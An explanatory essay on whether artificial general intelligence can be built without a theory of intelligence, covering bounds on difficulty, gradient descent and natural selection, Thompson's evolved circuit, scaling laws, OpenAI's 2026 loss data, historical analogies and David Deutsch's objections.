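# Can General Intelligence Be Built Without a Theory of It, and What Bounds the Time It Will Take?

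## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. A common objection to trying to build AGI is that nobody understands what intelligence is, so nobody can build it. On this view, the science has to come before the engineering and may take centuries, so forecasts that put AGI a few years or decades away have no basis.

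The usual reply sets an upper and a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. Human brains do the full range of human cognitive work, so the problem has a solution, and reaching it takes at most some finite amount of effort. That gives the upper bound. People have worked on artificial intelligence for about seventy years without producing AGI, so the problem must be at least as hard as what they have tried, which gives the lower bound. Someone who accepts both bounds can admit to knowing very little about intelligence and still say something about how hard it is to build.

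*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a short version of the reply. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding involved, and recent AI came out of gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers in the direction that reduces error. These examples refute the claim that understanding must always come first. They don't show that AGI is near, because the effort required can be finite and still be more than a civilisation can manage. The reply is useful for forecasting only once someone puts numbers on the bounds.

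### Where the reasoning comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the case at Stanford in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), where he pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. The octopus, for example, evolved its large brain, which forms a ring around its oesophagus, separately from the vertebrates. Several such examples gave him "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

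In the same essay, Moravec attributed AI's disappointing results so far to inadequate computing power. He estimated that a PDP-10, a mainframe common in AI laboratories at the time, ran about 1.6 million times too slowly to match the human visual system. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he drafted that July and revised in 1978, he granted that after thirty years of effort human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever.

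The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the evolutionary half of the argument into numbered premises in *The Singularity*. He also conceded that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date", and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and then been disappointed. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

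Moravec and Chalmers each made both halves of the argument, but neither described them as an upper and a lower bound on one quantity. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) credited the evolutionary argument to these two writers, among others, when they examined it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. The two-sided form seems to have no single author.

### What a theory of intelligence would be a theory of

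The objection depends on the word "understand", and people use it for at least three kinds of knowledge.

One is a general account of intelligence, which would explain what intelligence is in any animal, human or machine. Nobody has such an account. We can easily say that people are more general than fruit flies, but *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept*, another page on the book's website, acknowledges that no mature formal theory explains how generality works or how to measure it.

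It is also unclear whether a compact theory of intelligence exists. *How Intelligible is Intelligence* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) describes the disagreement. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, guessed that building a machine with human abilities would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", which implies a theory like those in physics, followed by a large engineering project. Other researchers, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, saw the human mind as a collection of special-purpose tricks with no simple structure underneath. If they are right, people who wait for a compact theory will never get one, though evolution assembled the tricks without it. Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence leaned modestly towards a compact theory.

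They also describe a piece of theory that doesn't yield a working machine. Computer scientists know of learning algorithms that, given unlimited data, predict any data source at least as well as any other computable predictor could. Such an algorithm fits in a hundred lines of Python but needs infinite computing power. The objection must therefore refer to something stronger than a correct definition or a theorem. It must refer to a complete theory of intelligence, an explanation good enough to derive a working design from.

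A different kind of knowledge is an understanding of how the human brain works. Scientific American's *Artificial Brains Are Imminent... Not* objected that neuroscientists lack this knowledge and so do not know what a brain simulation has to include. It compared such simulations to the "planes" that Melanesian cargo cults built out of palm fronds. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who plans to copy a brain, but it has much less force against someone who plans to train a machine that works in some other way.

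Another kind of theory is an account of how a particular trained model works. Gradient descent produces a very large collection of numbers, and the people who ran it can only partly explain why those numbers produce the model's behaviour. The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025) raised this as a reason to doubt the pursuit of AGI. But nobody can explain how a particular trained model works before it exists, so builders cannot need this knowledge in advance. If anything, the example supports the view that general intelligence can be built without a theory, since the developers built their models without this knowledge.

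A recipe is a procedure that produces the machine when someone follows it, and it differs from all of these accounts. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing any chemistry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, accepted in *MIRI's Approach* that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far with no formal understanding of probability theory, though they would have lacked the tools to understand their own algorithms. The institute wanted theory for a different purpose, to be confident that a very capable system would not find some bad solution that its testers had not anticipated.

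The book's website takes the same position. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* compares present-day AI to alchemy rather than chemistry, and elsewhere the site's writers say they wish people would understand general intelligence better before trying to build it. A person can consistently believe that AGI can arrive without a theory and that building it that way is dangerous, and the objection is only about whether it can arrive.

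### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

The definition of AGI given above concerns what a machine can do, not whether it pursues goals of its own, changes the economy or is conscious. Chalmers likewise stipulated that, for his argument, intelligence would be measured by behaviour alone. AGI also need not have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. Shulman and Bostrom thought AI was unlikely to perform at a uniformly human level unless it closely copied a brain, since software already outperformed people in many fields.

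Surveys of experts mostly ask about something stricter than AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both terms include physical work as well as cognitive work. In *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "every task" a very high bar because it goes well beyond intellectual tasks. A machine that could do any desk job but could not repair a roof would count as AGI but would not meet either survey definition. The same is true of a machine that could do everything, but at twice the cost of a human worker.

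The meaning of HLMI has also changed. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The newer definition replaces "most" with "every" and "at least as well" with "better", and adds a condition on cost. A chart that combines the older and newer forecasts therefore compares answers to different questions.

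The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). The researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116.

That gap of 69 years is hard to justify from the definitions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to economic deployment, which it takes FAOL, but not HLMI, to require. But the survey defines FAOL by what machines could do, whether or not any employer has adopted them. A more likely explanation is that people picture something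 different when they read "occupation" than when they read "task", and base their forecasts on what they picture.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested more precise targets in a review of AI forecasts last updated in 2016. Someone interested in the job market might ask when machines will be able to replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after twelve months of training and at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when a machine will match a 90th-percentile worker, at any cost, in a few occupations such as AI research and computer security. The foundation complained that existing forecasts of HLMI rarely had targets this precise. The panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical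 occupation. This target is closer to AGI in scope but requires a higher standard of performance.

### Three measures of difficulty

Suppose a family inherits a locked safe. They once watched their grandmother open it, so they know some combination works. The maker's manual says combinations have at most six digits, and the family dials shorter ones with leading zeros, so there are a million possible settings. They have tried the first thousand without success. If they continue in order, the whole search will take at least 1,001 tries and at most 1,000,000.

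The memory of the grandmother shows only that the safe can be opened. The figure of one million possible settings comes from the manual. Similarly, the existence of brains shows only that general intelligence is possible, and any numerical estimate for AGI has to come from further facts about what brains compute and how evolution produced them. Failed attempts may also seem to the person dialling more informative than they are. A thousand wrong settings rule out only 0.1% of the possibilities, and the next setting might be the right one.

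We can't tell from either bound when the safe will open. At ten seconds a setting, the family will finish within about 116 days. A machine that tries ten settings a second will finish within 28 hours, while a family that tries one a day may need more than 2,700 years. A locksmith who can listen to the mechanism might open it this afternoon, in which case the number of settings hardly matters.

The difficulty of building AGI can be measured in at least three units, and a limit on one is not a limit on the others. The first is computation, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for the total work of training a model and in FLOP/s (operations per second) for the speed needed to run one. The second is conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new ideas that scaling up existing methods would not have supplied. The third is years of research by skilled people.

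McCarthy saw this within three weeks of the date on Moravec's essay. In his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. In his view, AI was short of ideas, and even vastly more hardware might not make up for that.

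McCarthy used Moravec's own estimates to argue that speed was not all that was missing. By those estimates, a PDP-10 should be able to process a picture of a million pixels completely in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if only speed were missing, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw properly but took two days over each picture. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power.

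Operations and ideas can substitute for each other to some extent. Moravec noted that a program in the high-level language Lisp might need 10 to 100 times as much computing as one written by hand in machine code, but that a good Lisp program was easier to write. More hardware can therefore save research effort, and it can let researchers try schemes that they could previously only argue about. But nobody knows how many operations can replace an idea, so an estimate in one unit can't be converted into the other.

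The same caution applies to modern estimates based on the brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough in principle to perform the tasks that a human brain performs. His estimates exclude the training or engineering that could create such a system. If a computer of a certain speed can run a mind, that speed sets an upper limit on the hardware needed, but the search for the right program may still be short or very long.

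Even a firm limit on the research required would not fix a completion date. Work that takes 100,000 researcher-years might occupy 10,000 people for ten years if they can divide it up, and much longer if each idea depends on the one before it. The pace also depends on how much money and hardware people invest, and on whether they remain willing to. Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to his conclusions for this reason. By defeaters he meant disasters, disinclination and active prevention, any of which could stop people from building a machine they had the capacity to build.

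## How working designs are found without a theory

Someone without a theory can still make many versions of a thing, score them, and base the next versions on those that scored well. Repeated often enough, this process can produce a design that works for reasons its maker could not have explained. It needs something that can vary, a way to score the results, and a rule that carries good variations forward. Gradient descent and natural selection both have these parts, although they determine what changes in very different ways.

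### Gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which researchers write together as θ. A new language model has random weights, so it produces gibberish. Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats a short cycle, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes mathematically.

The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of it. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average over many tokens is the loss, L. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the formula to find the gradient, ∇L, which lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight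 were a little larger. Finally, the program moves every weight a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts y by multiplying x by θ. The training data contain one example, x = 2 and y = 6, and the loss is the squared error. If θ starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With η = 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8 and the loss would rise to 31.

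The program found the answer, 3, without being told it. Likewise, the people who train a language model don't supply rules of grammar or facts about chemistry, and they don't need to know what any particular weight will do. But they need a lot of other knowledge to choose the data, a loss whose slope a computer can calculate, a learning rate, and a network structure in which small changes to the weights can improve its performance. Researchers took decades to find choices that worked well in very large networks.

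Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI uses a variety of methods, but that they mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, which is a simpler and less interpretable process. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can store text in fewer bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten.

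### Natural selection in the same terms

In natural selection, the genome takes the place of the weights. Mutation and sexual recombination produce variations regardless of whether they help. The score is the number of offspring that survive to reproduce. Genomes that leave more copies become more common, so there is no separate update step.

Natural selection favors variants that leave more offspring, without any representation of what an eye or a memory is for. If a variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by 1% each generation. Ignoring chance, it goes from one in a thousand to half the population in about 694 generations. But chance matters a great deal while a variant is rare. By a standard approximation, a new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population.

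Gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than natural selection does. An animal's death doesn't show which of its genes was at fault. Backpropagation calculates a slope for every weight, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Finding those slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. But selection can work where gradient descent can't, because it doesn't need a formula or a slope, only copies that vary and differ in success.

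Evolution and gradient descent also produce different things. Evolution produced genomes that grow brains, and those brains then learn most of what they know during a lifetime. Gradient descent, as AI companies use it, mainly does the equivalent of this lifetime learning, within a structure that people designed. Comparing evolution with the training of a single model therefore leaves out the researchers, who used experiment and insight to do some of what evolution did by selection. Evolution needed no theory, but how much work it had to do is a separate question.

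Both processes depend on partial success. If every version scores zero until one is perfect, the scores provide no guidance and the search is no better than guessing.

### Thompson's circuit

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used selection to design an electronic circuit. He used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells and connections that software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. He gave it no clock, the steady pulse that engineers normally use to measure time in a digital circuit. Each cell reacts within nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary.

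A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit. Thompson began with 50 random strings, loaded them onto the chip in turn, played the two tones and measured the difference in average output voltage between the tones, so a circuit that responded slightly differently to each earned some credit. The better strings had more offspring, with crossover and occasional mutations. After a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. Even 5,000 generations of 50 circuits come to only 250,000 trials, out of about 10^542 possible strings.

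Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 37 of the 100 did. Five of those had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They may have affected their neighbours through electromagnetic coupling or the shared power supply. The circuit also behaved differently on other chips of the same model, and it was reliable only in roughly the temperature range in which it had evolved.

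Thompson's experiment is good evidence that selection can find designs engineers wouldn't normally produce. An engineer would have treated the cells as on/off switches and wanted a clock. The experiment is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because distinguishing two tones is a tiny task with an obvious score. The method also has a drawback: Thompson selected circuits for their performance on one chip in one laboratory, so the final circuit relied on the quirks of both.

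### Building a learner and understanding a brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses Thompson's circuit as the first example in his essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He reasons that if 37 logic gates can be this hard to explain, brains probably do some useful things in ways that are practically impossible to understand. A neuron has many physical properties besides its main one, and evolution could have put any of them to use.

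Byrnes's best biological case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons in crustaceans. Neuroscientists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, and still can't fully explain how it works. But its function is simple. It produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a line of Python. Byrnes argues more generally that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a brain circuit does something useful, there should be a comprehensible account of what it does and why that helps. People could then write ordinary code that does the same thing and ignore the biological details.

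Byrnes applies this most confidently to the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the human brain. He sees it as a fairly uniform learning machine that finds patterns, builds a predictive model and picks actions that bring reward. A builder would have to understand the learning algorithm, but not the detail an adult brain accumulates over decades of learning. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the complete design of a microscopic worm's nervous system. We know which abilities make up human intelligence, but nobody has a list of the worm's adaptations, which may include any number of small ones to events that happen once in several generations.

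Byrnes makes this argument in response to neuroscientists who expect an explanation of the brain to take centuries. He agrees with them about the full explanation but denies that AGI has to wait for it. But his argument doesn't remove the need for theory. The line of Python is easy to write because biologists already know that the ganglion's function is to keep a rhythm. "Learn patterns and choose rewarding actions" is a much looser specification. Byrnes believes researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex's algorithms, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

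Two of his supporting examples have also lost force. He cited the Riemann hypothesis and the five-state Busy Beaver, a problem about very short computer programs, as patterns that nobody could explain. An online collaboration solved the Busy Beaver problem in 2024, and mathematicians have had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, since November 2026, so some patterns that look inscrutable only need more work.

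Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a related conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods using more computation eventually won by a wide margin. In chess, programs built around human knowledge of the game lost to programs that used massive search. In Go, the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Speech recognition moved from hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep learning, and computer vision gave up hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the losing methods were the ones researchers found satisfying.

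In each of these fields, the people who had a theory of the subject did worse in the end than people who had a good learning method and a lot of hardware. But Sutton chose his cases in hindsight, and people had to design the general methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that image-recognition networks work as well as they do partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's history supports the claim that builders can do without a theory of what a mind contains, but not the stronger claim that computation alone is enough.

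### Scaling laws as a partial theory

In the Communications of the ACM article *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, said that experiments with deep networks had far outpaced theoretical analysis. In the same article, the physicist Adriano Barra complained that researchers wastefully guess how many artificial neurons each layer should have, see what happens and try again. He thought a theory that guided these choices could save a great deal of electricity.

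Scaling laws do part of that job. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to plan a large one. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

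DeepMind used this work to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those figures, A/N^α is 0.083 and B/D^β is 0.163, which gives a predicted loss of 1.94. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it 0.052 + 0.251 + 1.69 = 1.99. The formula correctly predicted that the smaller model would do better for roughly the same training compute. The previous scaling law, which a team at OpenAI published in 2020, implied using most of any extra compute for larger models, and companies had done so.

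The formula also predicts that the loss falls slowly. A model with ten times Chinchilla's weights, trained on ten times the data, needs about a hundred times the training compute, and its predicted loss is 1.81. At that loss, the model gives the right next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 16%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla.

These laws fit data well, but nobody has derived their constants from deeper principles. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) re-examined DeepMind's results and got different constants, including E = 1.82. Their version predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original prediction, and 1.89 for the model with a hundred times the compute. The two versions disagree more the further they extrapolate from the data. The constants also depend on the training methods and data. In *Pretraining progress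 is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on benchmark questions, since losses aren't comparable when the training data differ. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The formula includes the number of training tokens but not their quality.

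A larger gap is that the formula predicts loss, but people want to know what a model will be able to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It could also predict the model's success on many short programming problems. But prediction failed on one test, where earlier models had done steadily worse as they got larger and GPT-4 did well.

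Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a plot of performance against training compute, where performance stays near the level of guessing and then climbs sharply. Part of the sharp rise may come from the scoring, an objection that AI researcher Jason Wei sets out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, though he doesn't think it debunks the phenomenon. Multi-step arithmetic earns no credit unless every step is right, so steady improvement on the steps looks like a sudden jump in the share of problems solved. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve 11% of ten-step problems, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 90%.

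That makes the leap less mysterious but doesn't predict when models will solve the problems. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues report a regularity that helps somewhat. On several tasks, models of different sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell below the same threshold, after which they improved. Researchers could locate each threshold only after some models had crossed it.

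### A trend that changed in 2026

Pachocki's post also gave the pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity, of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. AI companies rarely publish such data. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are lower than Chinchilla's and can't be compared with them. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that an unreleased model had reached 0.732, which means it typically gave the right next token a probability of 48%.

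METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is about seven times the first.

A scaling law with fixed constants implies the opposite. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a constant fraction, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. But the law relates loss to model size and data, while METR's lines relate it to time. Loss can fall faster with time because a company suddenly spends more or finds a better recipe, and the law can still be correct in either case. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training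 is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these explanations.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposed a mundane cause for the steep stretch. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw did not claim to know this was true, but considered it the null hypothesis and faulted METR for leaving it out. The timing fits, and if this explanation is right, the steep stretch is partly catching up and extrapolating it for years would be a mistake.

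Others questioned the measurement, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubted. OpenAI acknowledged that its set of held-out code was small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the figures don't correct for this, the early part of the curve could look flatter than it should, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The change came too early to explain a drop in 2026.

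In the same data, loss and ability are only loosely connected. Mowshowitz noted that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The most important of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is trial and selection again, applied to a model that has already learned to predict. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

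In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores rose over time about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, still called loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), because it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

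Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. AI builders have a formula for allocating a training budget, but they learn what the resulting model can do by testing it.

### Steam engines, aeroplanes and bombs

People on both sides of the argument cite earlier technologies. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the analysis that began thermodynamics, and the science took its modern form around 1850. By then steam engines had been pumping mines for well over a century. Engineers, including James Watt, had improved them mostly by experiment. Watt's separate condenser greatly reduced the fuel they used.

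But Newcomen had some relevant science to draw on. His engine condensed steam under a piston and let the weight of the atmosphere push the piston down, and natural philosophers had worked out in the previous century that the atmosphere has weight. The early engines turned only perhaps 1% of the energy in their coal into useful work, and without Carnot's theory nobody could calculate how efficient an engine could be. So the steam engine supports both the claim that a machine can come before the theory that explains it and Barra's complaint about waste.

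The Wright brothers had more to work from, a published equation for lift that multiplied wing area, the square of the airspeed and two measured coefficients. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested around 200 small wing shapes. They concluded that a coefficient in use since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high. Their powered aeroplane flew in December 1903, before anyone had a satisfactory theory of why wings generate lift. Of the historical cases, this one most resembles present AI, because the brothers had a formula with fitted constants, corrected it by experiment on small models and used it to design a large one, roughly as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

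The atomic bomb could not have been built without theory. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it persuaded governments that the project was feasible. Nobody would have reached a bomb by tinkering, because ordinary uranium can't make one, the rare form is enormously expensive to separate, and a piece that is too small doesn't explode at all.

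These cases differ in whether partial success is visible and useful. A bad steam engine pumps some water and a bad wing gives some lift, so builders could improve what they had. Partial success is also visible and useful in language models, since a slightly better one has a slightly lower loss and is often worth more money. That is a reason to expect progress without a complete theory, for as long as improvements on the available scores lead towards general intelligence.

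Brooks doubts that improving deep learning will lead to human-level intelligence. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares deep learning to powered flight and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He expects deep learning to transform economies and daily life, as aeroplanes did. But a century of better aeroplanes would never get anyone to the Moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how hard the equivalent of escaping Earth's gravity will be. If Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, its surface gravity would be twice as strong and chemical rockets might not lift people into orbit. Two hundred years ago no one could have shown whether such rockets would reach the Moon, and he thinks people know just as little now about the technology needed for human-level intelligence.

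As in the analogy, a method could improve steadily by its own measure and still be unable to reach the goal. Brooks admits that he found the analogy after forming his beliefs, so it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. A commenter on his post objected that there is nothing of interest between the Earth and the Moon, whereas work toward human-level AI should produce many useful fragments of a mind along the way. Engineers can calculate the height at which the air gets too thin for wings to work, but Brooks gives no such calculation for the limits of neural networks. The scaling laws don't provide one either, because they estimate the lowest loss a model could reach but not what a model with that loss would be able to do.

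## The case that a theory must come first

Brooks gave no reason in principle why better neural networks should stop short of human-level intelligence, but other writers have. A physicist argues that builders lack an essential piece of philosophy, two critics of AI argue that the necessary mathematics doesn't exist, and a group of cognitive and computer scientists say they have proved that learning to behave like a person takes an impossible amount of computation. If any of them is right, trial and scoring will fail however long people keep at it.

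### Explanations that nobody can list in advance

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, has no doubt that AGI is possible. He argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and that a brain is a physical object. Yet in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he wrote that attempts to build AGI had made no progress whatever in six decades. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, disputed this and cited probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, as an important advance.

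Deutsch's main argument is that programmers need to know how a mind creates explanations, because they can't specify a general intelligence by listing its correct outputs. Someone who wants a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit could in principle write out a table of inputs and outputs for the programmer to match. But someone who wants a program that produces new explanations of dark matter can't list the acceptable outputs. Anyone who could would already have the explanations, and a program that returned one of them would have created nothing. Deutsch thinks that finding out how a mind creates explanations is a job for philosophy.

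Deutsch doesn't expect learning from data to fill the gap. The editor's introduction to *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes his view, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientific theories are bold conjectures and that evidence tests them but doesn't supply them. In one of Deutsch's examples, most people in 1999 had only ever seen years that began with 19, but they expected the next one to begin with 20 because they understood how the calendar worked.

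Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) adds that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, just as a computer either can run any program or can't. If so, getting better at particular tasks would not bring a machine closer to that ability. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The all-or-nothing claim challenges trial and scoring more seriously than the argument about specifications does, because trial and scoring needs partial successes to reward.

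A fairly direct answer to the argument about specifications is that a builder needs only a way to recognise a good output, not a list of correct ones. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would have to write down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI could help find one. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Creative Blocks* similarly replied that creativity must be some form of search, which experience with similar problems makes more efficient. But no program can mark an explanation of dark matter as reliably as it can check a proof, so Deutsch could say that builders don't know how to supply good criticism.

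Evolution is a problem for the all-or-nothing argument, because natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for their explanations. Deutsch himself argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another's behaviour, and that the general ability came with it. If a search that rewarded copying produced general intelligence, we can't rule out that a search that rewards predicting text will do so too. Flight also evolved among the descendants of animals that couldn't fly, without any of them understanding it, which weakens Deutsch's comparison of building AGI without understanding it to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we make them tall enough.

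Deutsch has not changed his view as the systems have improved. In an interview with The Spectator Australia, he said that the AI community was "nowhere near achieving" AGI and that existing large language models were not the way to achieve it. In July 2026 he led a discussion for the Oxford programme Technology, Computation and Superintelligence on the limitations of these models.

Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes his September 2025 meeting with OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having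 your own story*. The choice of problem matters to him because he thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", whereas a language model answers prompts.

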